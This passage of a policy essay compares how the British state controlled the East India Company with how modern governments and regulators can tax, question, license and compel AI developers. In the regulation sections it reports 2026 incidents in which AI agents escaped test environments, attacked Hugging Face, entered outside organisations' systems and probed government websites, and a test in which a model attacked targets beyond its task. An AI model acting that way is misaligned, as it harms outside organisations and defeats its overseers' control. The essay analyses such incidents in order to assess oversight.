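The older figures are rough. O'Brien calls his ratios up to 1707 "conjectures", because historians have to reconstruct national income for those years, and the *New York Review* says the data for the 1810s are "of shaky reliability". Charts covering several centuries can hide this uncertainty. Our World in Data's *The growth of government in the UK* (2026) joins one source for the years before 1700 to another for the years after, and interpolates missing years. The choice of denominator also matters. A scholar quoted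 in Marginal Revolution's *Was there ever a Chinese tea party?* (2011) puts British taxes in the later eighteenth century at 16–24% of commodity output, which is smaller than national income. The OECD counts local taxes and social security contributions, while the British figures mostly leave out local taxes, which paid for poor relief worth about 1% of national income. None of these problems is large enough to close the gap between then and now.

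Early modern Britain had substantial fiscal capacity. O'Brien finds that tax revenue rose sixteenfold in real terms between 1670 and 1810, while national output only tripled. Economic growth alone cannot explain that increase, much of which came from how the state collected its taxes.

### The excise service, and why it could not inspect Calcutta

In *The Sinews of Power* (1989), the historian John Brewer called eighteenth-century Britain a fiscal-military state, meaning one that organised its taxes, borrowing and administration to pay for war. His book overturned an older view of Britain as a small, weak and decentralised state. O'Brien estimates that the armed forces received about 70% of the money the state raised in peacetime and up to 90% in wartime.

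The excise, a tax on particular goods such as beer, spirits, soap and candles, was central to his argument. Its officers also collected duties on some imports. Until 1683 the Crown leased its collection to private contractors. It then made the contractors' managers and staff into a government department. According to the University of Warwick's *Alcohol and the fiscal military state*, a teaching handout that draws on Brewer, recruits had to pass an examination, and by 1725 the Excise employed a third of all government officials. By 1770 it had divided the country into 53 districts, called collections, where officers known as footwalkers and outriders did most of the measuring. By 1783 Britain had more customs and excise officers than Anglican clergymen.

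Excise law named the taxable goods precisely, separating strong beer from small beer, for example, and wax candles from tallow ones. Producers had to work at licensed sites. An officer came at set stages of production, measured the quantity, calculated the tax and told the producer when to pay. The excise department promoted officers on merit, paid pensions and watched for corruption. Between 1685 and 1785 its contribution to the king's revenue grew 19.5 times, while the customs service's contribution grew 5.5 times. Patronage and fees survived in the customs service.

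Some of this praise may be too generous. The *New York Review* cites Duncombe Park, the huge country house that the first two receivers-general of the Excise built, as a reason to doubt that Parliament had eliminated corruption in the department. The growth in revenue is better evidence that the system worked than its reputation for honesty is.

An excise officer had a hold over a brewer because he knew where the beer was and could measure it in the vat, return a few days later and take the brewer before the magistrates if the quantities did not match. Ministers could not check on the council in Calcutta this way, because the Excise had no officers there and no legal authority over the Company's government. Ministers also needed to know things that were harder to measure than beer, such as whether a councillor had accepted a present or whether a war had been necessary. Even the Company's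 own bookkeeping never met the standard its head office demanded, according to *From Ledger to Budget*.

Britain's power to tax was limited even in places much closer than India. O'Brien calls Scotland's and Ireland's contributions to their own defence "pathetically inadequate". Parliament's attempt to extend stamp and excise duties to the thirteen American colonies helped provoke the revolution in which Britain lost them. In Britain's own ports, smugglers were well organised and customs officers were easy to bribe. *Policing the Ports* (2018) quotes O'Brien's finding that the government could not collect duty on a larger share of taxable imports until the navy and the militia helped the customs service after 1793.

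The state also had little information about rich people at home. Property owners accepted taxes on beer but resisted any official inquiry into their incomes, so the land tax relied on old valuations and local quotas for more than a century. Pitt introduced the first income tax in 1799, during the war with revolutionary France. It raised more for the war than any other tax, yet Parliament abolished it in 1816 against the wishes of a powerful cabinet. O'Brien thinks no state in western Europe could have run an effective system of direct taxes much before the mid-nineteenth century, which is close to Mann's date for taxing income at source.

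Britain therefore had great power to tax physical goods at known places, as long as the people who paid had come to accept the tax. Officials can easily reach an American AI developer, so in this respect it is much more like the brewer than the Calcutta council. But an officer who measured a data centre's electricity use or checked its invoices would learn little about what the models running there could do.

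### When the state needed private money

Taxation can give a state a hold over a firm, but a state that is short of money can also become dependent on a firm. England's government depended on its tax farmers in this way and later ended that dependence.

Tax farmers were syndicates of merchants who paid the Crown a fixed annual sum for the right to collect a tax, and kept anything they collected above it. They also lent the king money against the taxes they were about to collect. While negotiating a new lease in 1670, the customs farmers asked Charles II to promise them allowances if he fought another war with the Dutch. His ministers would not let "monied men" question the king's control of foreign policy. They cancelled the contract, repaid the farmers' loans and set up a royal customs service.

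The Crown could do this because it had found other ways to collect taxes and borrow money, which freed ministers from depending on the farmers. Its officials had learned the farmers' work by supervising them for decades, and many of the farmers' employees went to work for the Crown. During the Dutch war of 1672–74, Parliament also began to guarantee royal loans, which let the Treasury borrow from investors outside the farmers' circle.

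A generation later, after an expensive war with France, Parliament found another source of quick money in the East India trade. In 1698 it promised the trade to investors who would lend the government £2 million at 8% interest, and these investors formed the rival company. The old Company had offered only £700,000. The £2 million loan was as much as James II had spent on his army and navy in a year, and about as much as the entire royal debt in his reign. When the two companies completed their merger in 1709, the united Company lent another £1.2 million without extra interest, and Parliament extended the Company's privileges. The Company lent a further £1 million in 1744 in return for another extension.

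In these bargains the Company offered loans that the state badly needed, but its position weakened as the state found more lenders. O'Brien puts the national debt at £834 million by the end of the Napoleonic Wars. The Company's loans between 1698 and 1744 totalled £4.2 million, about 0.5 per cent of that.

The £400,000 a year that the Company agreed to pay in 1767 falls between these extremes. It was about 4% of British public revenue, which was then roughly £10 million a year. That share understates the payment's importance to ministers, because interest and other charges on the national debt took about half of peacetime spending in this period. The payment was equal to around 8% of what remained. In the same year the Commons had also cut the land tax from four shillings in the pound to three, against the government's wishes, which cost the Treasury about £500,000.

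Ministers could have managed without the £400,000, but the payment probably discouraged them from interfering in Bengal. While the Company paid, the Treasury received a share of the Bengal revenues and had a reason not to disturb the people who collected them.

The Company's trade was worth more to the state than these payments. *The Triumph and Denouement of the British Fiscal State* (O'Brien, 2007) calculates that Britain collected £542.1 million in extra taxes for its wars between 1793 and 1815. Tea provided £36.2 million, or nearly 7%, more than any other source except the income tax and the malt tax. The Company was the only legal importer of tea, but tea drinkers ultimately bore most of the tax, and other merchants could have imported the tea if the law had allowed it. The government depended more on the tea trade than on the Company, and it kept taxing tea after Parliament ended the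 monopoly in 1833.

### How much would Washington miss one developer's money?

The same calculation for an AI developer gives a much smaller figure. At the end of September 2026, Axios, citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue, an estimate of a year's sales at the current rate, at close to $70 billion. That estimate is uncertain, as The Business Times had reported just over $40 billion in August. The US federal government received about $5.2 trillion in fiscal year 2025. OpenAI's entire revenue, on the higher estimate, would be about 1.3% of that.

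This comparison exaggerates the government's dependence, because the £400,000 is what the Company paid the government, while OpenAI's revenue is everything its customers pay it. The federal tax on company profits is 21%. If a fifth of OpenAI's revenue were taxable profit, which is a generous assumption, it would owe about $2.9 billion.

| Amount | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The Company's payment under the 1767 agreement, £400,000 a year | British public revenue, about £10 million | About 4% |
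| OpenAI's entire annualised revenue, about $70 billion | US federal receipts, about $5.2 trillion | About 1.3% |
| Tax on an assumed OpenAI profit of $14 billion | US federal receipts, about $5.2 trillion | About 0.06% |

On these figures, the Company's payment mattered about seventy times as much to the British state as OpenAI's tax bill would to the American one. Allowing for debt interest changes little, because interest takes only about a fifth of federal receipts. The US government also borrows from a very large number of investors, so no single firm can trade a loan for privileges.

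The amount of tax AI firms pay is hard to establish. OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear to have published their tax payments, but large listed companies report theirs. Alphabet, which owns Google, recorded an income tax charge of $19.7 billion on pre-tax profits of about $120 billion in 2024. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models as well as its own software, recorded $21.8 billion for the year to June 2025. These charges cover taxes in every country, can differ from the cash paid in the year, and come mostly from advertising, software and cloud computing. Even if all the money had gone to the US federal government, either charge would have been only about 0.4% of federal receipts.

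Taxes on company profits provided only 6.5% of American tax revenue in 2022, against 45.3% from taxes on personal incomes, according to Tax Foundation's *OECD tax revenue by country 2024* (2024). AI developers therefore probably contribute more through the taxes that their employees and investors pay than through their own. A collapse in the value of AI companies could noticeably reduce those receipts, but that risk comes from the government's dependence on a whole industry and on the stock market, which no single developer could easily use as a threat.

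### Taxation as a means of discipline

Fiscal independence protects the government from pressure. It does not follow that taxes are a good way to put pressure on a developer.

A firm that makes no profit owes little or no tax on profits, however large its sales. AI developers have spent enormous sums on computing power and research, and American law lets a company use past losses to offset up to 80% of its taxable income in later years. Since 2025, companies have also been able to immediately deduct the cost of research done in the United States and of much new equipment. A developer that becomes profitable may therefore owe little tax for some time, and a higher tax rate might not add much to its bill for years.

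The excise influenced how firms worked because officers measured production itself. O'Brien describes how its rules discouraged small, scattered workshops and inconvenient methods of manufacture, and favoured large producers in towns, which officers could assess easily. A tax on profits has no comparable effect on how a developer trains or tests a model, since a profitable developer could pay it and carry on as before. A tax on the computing power used for training would be more like the excise, since officials would have to count chips at known sites, but they would still have to find out whether a particular model was dangerous.

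The 1767 agreement, which left the Company's government of Bengal unchanged, is an early example of the problem. The payments may eventually have helped Parliament unintentionally. The shortfall that the directors admitted in July 1772 equalled a little over three years of payments at £400,000 a year, so the levy probably helped cause the crisis that forced the Company to ask for a loan. But a state can hardly rely on bankrupting a firm to control it, especially if the state's army and economy use the firm's services.

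A large budget gives a government better options for dealing with a developer than taxing it heavily does. The government can pay specialists to examine the developer, buy from a competitor, build its own computing facilities or compensate people who lose a service. Eighteenth-century ministers could do much less of this in India because they spent most of their money on the armed forces and debts from earlier wars. Modern governments have heavy commitments too, but the cost of supporting a second supplier would be modest compared with US federal receipts of $5.2 trillion.

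Withholding government business is less promising. Even if the Pentagon spent all $200 million of its OpenAI contract in one year, that would be about 0.3% of an annual revenue of $70 billion, so cancelling the contract would directly cost the firm little income. The firm could suffer more if the cancellation damaged its reputation or led other customers to leave.

Spending on alternatives is therefore the stronger use of the state's money, but it works slowly. Charles II could dismiss the customs farmers because his officials already understood the business and could take over its staff. A government that wanted to do without a leading AI developer would also need people who could run or replace the developer's systems, and it would have to compete with AI developers to hire them.

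## What can regulators do to an AI developer, and what can they see?

The British government had no permanent office to supervise the East India Company until the Board of Control began work in 1784. Modern states have many offices that supervise companies, and by the end of 2026 several were questioning AI developers. Their legal powers differ widely, and most know less about the developers than those powers suggest.

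### What an agency adds to a legislature

A regulatory agency is a public body that applies a law to particular firms. Its staff stay in their jobs between scandals, so they can learn how an industry works and compare what a firm tells them now with what it told them three years ago. They can usually order the firm to produce documents and penalise it for refusing or lying. Many agencies can also inspect firms, as excise officers did when they measured a brewer's vats. An agency acts under existing law, so it does not have to win a vote each time it uses these powers.

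A modern regulator can also choose from a range of penalties, whereas Parliament's main choice in 1772 was whether to rescue the Company or let it fail. The regulator can begin with a written question, go on to a fine and keep a ban in reserve, so it can discipline a firm with little harm to the state.

But an agency has only the powers a legislature has given it, and it has to know about a problem before it can act.

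### The European Commission's new powers

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has the widest powers written specifically for frontier AI. The EU's 2024 AI Act puts duties on firms that provide general-purpose AI models. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks, have outside experts test the models, keep them secure and report serious incidents. The Commission has had the power to enforce these duties, through its AI Office, since 2 August 2026.

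The AI Office starts by asking for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission require a developer to produce documents and anything else it needs to check compliance. If the answers are not good enough, Article 92 lets the Commission demand access to the model and evaluate it. Under Article 93, it can ask the developer to fix a problem, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act punishes refusal with a fine.

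The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, a Swiss news report. In August 2026 Reuters reported, citing a source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. For a firm with turnover of $65 billion, the maximum would be:

0.03 × $65 billion = $1.95 billion

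That is about eleven days' revenue. However, $65 billion is a run rate based on recent sales, while the Act uses turnover from the firm's previous financial year. The faster a developer grows, the smaller the maximum fine is relative to its current revenue. If a firm now selling at a rate of $65 billion a year had booked $10 billion the year before, the Commission could fine it at most $300 million, or less than two days' revenue at its current rate.

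The Commission used its new powers within a month. Mätzler, a lawyer who advises firms on EU rules, dates the first requests to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while Mondaq gives 29 August. In one set of requests, the Commission asked developers of advanced models about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor models after release. It sent another set to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data.

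In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests for information. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, adds that the AI Office had found the documents the two firms disclosed voluntarily insufficient. On 6 November the AI Office sent both firms further questions about incidents in which their AI agents, models that carry out tasks on computers with little human help, had escaped from test environments. Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the Commission always starts with requests for information and can open investigations later.

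The Commission may not have the authority it claims over these incidents. Some lawyers argue that the Act covers only models already on the market, and the agents escaped during tests. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission would not apply the rules to testing as such. But they said the Act does apply once a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. If the courts accept that reading, the Commission could punish an escape but would have little control over the tests that could lead to one.

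OpenAI and Anthropic are based in the United States, not the EU. The EU's strongest sanction is to exclude a model from its large and rich market, and a developer that disliked the terms could leave. Even if the Commission won every case it brought, that would not show whether an American developer can defy the US government.

### The Federal Trade Commission and the states

The main American regulator to act so far is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection and competition law across most of the economy. News of its investigation came out on 30 September. In mid-October it confirmed it had sent OpenAI and Anthropic subpoenas, which are legally enforceable demands for evidence. According to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, the agency wants documents about security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials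 and content about privacy policies. An unnamed source told Axios that the FTC also planned to question top executives at both firms and to send demands to other AI companies later.

The FTC did not need a new law for this, because the statute it enforces already bans unfair and deceptive business practices in general terms. Its remedies can be severe. In 2021 it made the photo app company Everalbum delete algorithms developed with users' pictures. But the FTC generally cannot fine a firm the first time it deceives customers. It has to obtain an order first and can then seek penalties if the firm breaks the order.

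The general wording also limits what the FTC can look for. The agency can investigate whether a developer misled its customers about safety or treated them unfairly. It has no clear mandate to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release, so a developer that described a dangerous model honestly might face little risk of FTC action.

The states have gone further in writing rules for frontier AI. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to publish their safety plans and report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, an amount that a firm with $65 billion in annual revenue takes in about every eight minutes.

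California's definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers losing control of a model if someone dies or is injured, and a model deceiving its developer if the deception shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. A developer might not have to report that its agent broke into another company's computers if nobody was injured.

New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. Fines run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has a law on audits, which use an outside examiner so that the state does not rely entirely on what developers report about themselves. State attorneys general can also use older laws. In mid-October, eight of them sued OpenAI, alleging that it broke consumer-protection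 law.

These state laws may not survive. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that in December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state rules on AI, and that in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a single national standard. A national standard could be weaker or stronger than the state laws it replaced.

| Authority | What it can require | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Documents, incident reports and access to the model | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
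| Federal Trade Commission | Documents and testimony | Usually an order first, then penalties for breaking it |
| California | Published safety plans and incident reports | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, from January 2027 | Published safety plans and incident reports | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| White House framework and Accord | Nothing | None |

### Executive Order 14409 and the framework nobody has published

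The last row of the table covers the US government's voluntary programme for frontier AI developers. Trump created its first part on 2 June 2026 by signing Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

The order gave federal agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations, and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, decides which models qualify. The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether its model is covered and, if so, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. The government helps choose these partners. Because they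 receive the model before the public does, the public may wait longer than 30 days for it.

Under Section 3(c), these provisions cannot be read to authorize "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", and a developer could ignore the framework without breaking any law.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, warns that the scheme could miss dangerous models if major developers declined to take part, if officials defined covered models too narrowly or if the review period were too short. It also notes that the order relies on money agencies already have, and that the Treasury had not specifically asked for 2027 funding for the clearinghouse it must set up to share information about software flaws.

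The tests are also limited to cyber capabilities, so a model that made biological weapons easier to produce but was unremarkable at hacking would not become a covered frontier model.

The agencies finished the framework by early August, and the White House invited AI companies to a meeting about it, but the government has not published it. Officials would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). It was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covered and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

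Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing a cyber test would help developers train models to pass it and might also help attackers. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* proposes keeping the tests classified but publishing a simpler measure, such as the computing power used to train a model, so that developers know when to expect a review. Outsiders currently cannot tell whether a developer has followed the framework, and Congress would struggle to judge whether it works.

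### Does the framework work as a licence?

Several writers think the framework has become compulsory in practice. *What Should Be Done*, a June essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, called the order a de facto approval regime. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, makes the case at greater length. Conner wrote that article and also the one on the framework's secrecy, so those two articles are not independent.

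Their best evidence is OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to take Anthropic's Fable model offline. Two weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said the government had asked for this, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad release.

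The government therefore disciplined OpenAI, a leading developer, by making it change its plans for twelve days, apparently without issuing an order. The Center for American Progress is certain that OpenAI had the government's treatment of Anthropic in mind. That is plausible, but OpenAI may also have wanted to stay on good terms with an important customer, or agreed that the model needed more checks.

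According to an essay in Just Security, the president could not lawfully have created a licensing system without a statute authorising it, and the order cites none. Courts would quickly block an attempt to enforce such a system. If a developer refused a request to delay a release, officials could not punish it for disobeying the framework. They would have to use some other power, such as export controls, and perhaps defend that use in court.

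Both sides could be right, because the critics describe how developers behave and the essay describes what a court would enforce. A licensing system normally has published criteria, applies to everyone in the same position and lets firms appeal. As far as anyone outside can tell, the arrangement with OpenAI had none of these features. It gave the government considerable influence over one release date, but only as long as the developer believed that refusing would be worse for it than complying.

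The informality could also let a president use power over developers to reward friends and punish enemies rather than to protect the public. The Center for American Progress imagines officials giving one political party early access to a new model before an election and denying it to the other. *AI+ Government*, an Axios newsletter, calls the administration's case-by-case interventions a "shadow AI policy" that shapes the industry without stating any rules.

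Members of Congress have proposed replacements. The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require transparency, independent audits and security testing. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders when it receives a report of a serious incident.

### The September Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September, after a summer of incidents, Trump and six technology companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the president's new term for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control the companies promised to set up. Each company would monitor what its models can do during training and use, and an internal team would check that the monitoring worked.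 An outside auditor would check both, and an independent board committee would receive the reports and make sure the company fixed any problems.

These arrangements are sensible, and listed companies already have similar ones for their accounts. But financial auditors work under laws and professional standards that specify what they must check. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord has no government-appointed auditor and no common method of testing. The companies are to work out standards among themselves. The auditors' reports go to the board. Trump called the Accord morally binding and said the companies should police themselves.

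The White House added deadlines on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim to" have their board committees meet by then. The deadlines make failure easier to notice, but the Accord still has no penalty for missing one.

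On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to oversee this work. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads it, and its other leaders include Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it until about 12 February 2027 to settle how the government should handle the technology. It commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting, according to a White House account.

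The Force's leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". One of them, Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, will set up a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches and similar problems. Requiring developers to use it would presumably take a statute or a contract. For now, the warning carries weight mainly because of who gave it. Ferguson's agency can issue subpoenas, and Michael's department is a large customer.

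The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes its job as coordinating prosecutions and civil cases that involve AI. Prosecutors may have to notify the task force before they seek charges. The task force could make enforcement better informed, but it could also help senior officials stop a case, especially as its duties under its founding memorandum include advising on legislation that promotes innovation "without burdensome regulation".

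### How governments found out about the incidents of 2026

The Force's leaders had good reason to complain about late notification. In several of the year's incidents, AI agents reached outside organisations' systems during tests, and the people who most needed to know often learned of it late.

The attack on Hugging Face is the best documented. According to OpenAI's technical report, published in August, it took place between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. For a week OpenAI could not have given a regulator a full report, because it did not know what had happened.

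On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations in tests dating back to April. Australia's government learned only after a delay that an OpenAI agent had accessed a portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. In late September the Associated Press reported OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had probed US government websites during the summer. The Australian and US governments have far greater intelligence capabilities than most companies, but they still depended at least partly on OpenAI to explain what had happened.

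The Commission's experience is more worrying, because it already had a legal right to incident reports. Virkkunen said that OpenAI and Anthropic had filed them. But ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), a Portuguese account of her meeting with journalists, reports that she admitted the Commission had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. In new questions to the companies, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Virkkunen added that the companies themselves sometimes don't know what their agents are doing.

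The Board of Control read the directors' papers, but the directors were often poorly informed themselves. A regulator that asks a developer about its agents can likewise learn only what the developer has found out.

AI agents leave much better records than the Company's officials did, provided that someone keeps and reads them. On 26 August METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an independent investigation of the Hugging Face attack, which found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in. METR reconstructed the behaviour of hundreds of agents within about six weeks, less time than a letter from Calcutta usually took to reach London. It was able to do this because OpenAI gave it access after the damage was done.

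### Staff, budgets and what independent testers have found

Regulators need skilled staff to use such records, and the bodies that specialise in frontier AI are small. The EU's AI Office had a little over 125 staff in 2025, and only some of them worked on the safety of the most capable models. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has reported more than 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year. In the United States, Congress set aside up to $10 million in 2024 for the equivalent institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The FTC is bigger, with roughly 1,200 staff and a budget of about $425 million, but it covers most of the American economy.

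OpenAI alone employs several thousand people. A developer with $65 billion in annual revenue takes in the UK institute's yearly budget in about half a day, and $10 million in less than an hour and a half. Revenue is a crude comparison, because developers spend most of it on computing and on building products. A regulator also doesn't need as many researchers as a developer has, just as an excise service didn't need as many officers as breweries had workers. But developers can clearly outbid regulators for the specialists that regulators do need.

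These figures also leave out the NSA, which has a very large technical workforce and a secret budget. The US government may therefore be able to test models far better than its civilian institute's funding suggests. Outsiders cannot check how many people the NSA has assigned to testing models, or what they have found.

Even a small body like the UK institute can find out how a model behaves if it has access to it. The institute tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable public model, before release and with OpenAI's safeguards against cyber misuse switched off. The Next Web reported on 28 September that, in a simulation, the model attacked targets outside its assigned task without being asked to in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

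This simulation lacked the safeguards that ordinary users encounter, so the 29.2% does not measure how often the public version would do the same. It still gives a government information about the model's behaviour that an incident report could not. The comparison with the earlier model also suggests that this behaviour became more common as the models improved.

The institute has studied risks that might never produce an incident report. In a June preprint from the institute and the University of Oxford, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. A population could become easier to manipulate without anyone noticing an event that a company would have to report.

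Independent tests are particularly valuable because developers may have reasons to exaggerate the dangers of their systems as well as to conceal them. A regulator that has only the company's word cannot tell whether a warning is accurate. According to cash.ch, Virkkunen has suggested that the industry's warnings about catastrophic AI could be partly marketing. She added that a company that considers its system very dangerous should not put it on the market.

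However, Britain has no law that obliges a developer to hand over a model before release, and the institute cannot stop a release, whatever it finds. It tested Astra because OpenAI cooperated. The institute currently has better published evidence about some models than the AI Office, which has far stronger legal powers. Washington might also restrict what the institute sees, if the unpublished framework prevents American developers from sharing covered models with other governments, a possibility Conner's question raised.

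## What do emergency powers allow, and where do they stop?

A regulator needs a statute, a staff and usually several months to make a firm act. James I and Charles I made the East India Company meet their demands without any of these.

### What the Stuart kings could take

In 1622 the Company's ships helped a Persian army capture Hormuz, an island fortress at the mouth of the Persian Gulf, from the Portuguese. England was at peace with Spain and Portugal, which then shared a king, so the Company's winnings may not have been legal. The Duke of Buckingham, James I's favourite, claimed a tenth of them as Lord High Admiral and put their total value at £100,000. The Company resisted until officials detained its outgoing ships in 1624. A fleet that left too late could miss the winds and lose a year's trade. By the usual account, the Company paid Buckingham and the king £10,000 each.

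In December 1635 Charles licensed a group under the merchant Sir William Courteen to trade at places in the East Indies where the Company had no settlement. He did so without giving the three years' notice he needed to cancel the Company's monopoly. Charles was to share in the venture's profits, and one of its backers, Endymion Porter, served in his bedchamber. The Company then found it harder to raise money from investors. Courteen's venture also did badly, and the Company absorbed what remained of it around 1650.

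By the summer of 1640 Charles needed money for a war against the Scots, and Parliament had refused him taxes. He bought the Company's stock of pepper, about 607,500 pounds in weight, on credit at 2s. 1d. a pound and sold it for cash at 1s. 8d. He owed £63,284 for goods that brought him £50,627. He missed the payments, and the Company recovered only part of the debt. The deal is usually described as a "forced purchase", which may be slightly too strong, because the Company agreed a price and received bonds from guarantors. But merchants who depended on a royal charter would have found it hard to refuse.

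In Mann's terms, the kings had considerable despotic power over the Company, since they could break a promise or stop a fleet without negotiating with anyone, but they had little infrastructural power. They could seize only what was near them, such as ships in port, pepper in a London warehouse and the value of their own grant. They had no officials in Asia to tell them what the Company was doing there, and no way to turn its trade into a large, regular income without damaging that trade. Charles gave up a fifth of the pepper's price because he had no quicker way to raise money.

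### The Defense Production Act, title by title

An American president can intervene in a firm's business much more than Charles could, but needs legal authority to do so. The Defense Production Act (DPA) gives presidents some of that authority in advance. Congress passed it in September 1950, early in the Korean War. The original act had seven titles, or parts. Congress let four expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog.

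| Title | Power | Status |
|---|---|---|
| I | Put defence orders first and allocate goods and services | In force |
| II | Requisition property | Expired in 1953 |
| III | Finance production | In force |
| IV | Set ceilings on prices and wages | Expired in 1953 |
| V | Settle labour disputes | Expired in 1953 |
| VI | Control consumer and property loans | Expired in 1953 |
| VII | Demand information, approve voluntary agreements and other general provisions | In force |

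Title I of the Defense Production Act gives the president two powers. Under the priorities power, he can require a firm to accept a defence order and fill it before other customers' orders. Under the allocation power, he can direct materials, services and facilities to particular uses "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary or appropriate for national defence. The section's opening words, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *50 U.S.C. § 4511*, exclude employment contracts from the priorities power, so the government cannot use a priority order to make a developer's researchers work for it.

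Sources differ on whether the president must always find that a material is scarce before using Title I of the Defense Production Act (DPA). The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes this finding as a general condition. The DPA's official text on GovInfo, the government's publishing site, requires it only to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. Under that wording, an ordinary priority order needs only the broader finding that it would promote national defence.

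Title III of the Defense Production Act (DPA) lets the president use loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies to increase production of what national defence requires. The government cannot use it to compel an unwilling firm, but could use it to pay for a second supplier. Congress has provided at least $13.1 billion for DPA activities since the 2020 fiscal year. The Pentagon asked for about $30.4 billion for 2027, much of it for chemicals, minerals and munitions.

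Title VII lets officials require reports, issue subpoenas, take sworn testimony and inspect a firm's records and premises, either to administer the Act or to study whether American industry can support national defence. It also lets the government approve voluntary agreements between firms and gives the participants a defence against antitrust claims. AI developers could perhaps use such an agreement to coordinate on security, which competition law might otherwise discourage.

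The criminal penalties are light for a large company. A person who wilfully disobeys a Title I order or a Title VII demand for information faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. General federal sentencing law may allow a larger fine. Prison is a more serious threat to a developer's executives. The government can also ask a court to order compliance, and a firm that ignored the court could face much heavier sanctions for contempt.

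The Act also has an expiry date. Congress has renewed it at least 53 times, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, but let it lapse from October 1990 to August 1991 and again in October and November 2025. The Gulf War was fought during the first lapse, so the government had to rely on older procurement laws. After two short extensions, the Act was due to expire on 30 September 2026. Congress then moved the date to 11 December 2026 in a clause printed in the Congressional Record (2026) for 1 September, and the president signed the bill the next day (White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law*, 2026). The Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) predicted that Congress would deal with the many programmes expiring on 11 December through a large year-end package, short extensions or both.

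Some of the Defense Production Act would survive a lapse. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists four sections that do not expire, including those on voluntary agreements and on protecting firms from lawsuits for obeying orders. The law firm Haynes Boone explains that agencies could not issue new priority contracts, but firms would continue to carry out existing ones. A lapse could therefore weaken the government's position if it needed to start using the Act against a developer.

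### A priority order from finding to delivery

A military order for computing capacity would be a fairly ordinary use of the Act. Suppose the US Army needs 10,000 AI chips for 60 days to analyse drone footage, but the cloud company with suitable chips has rented them all to other customers.

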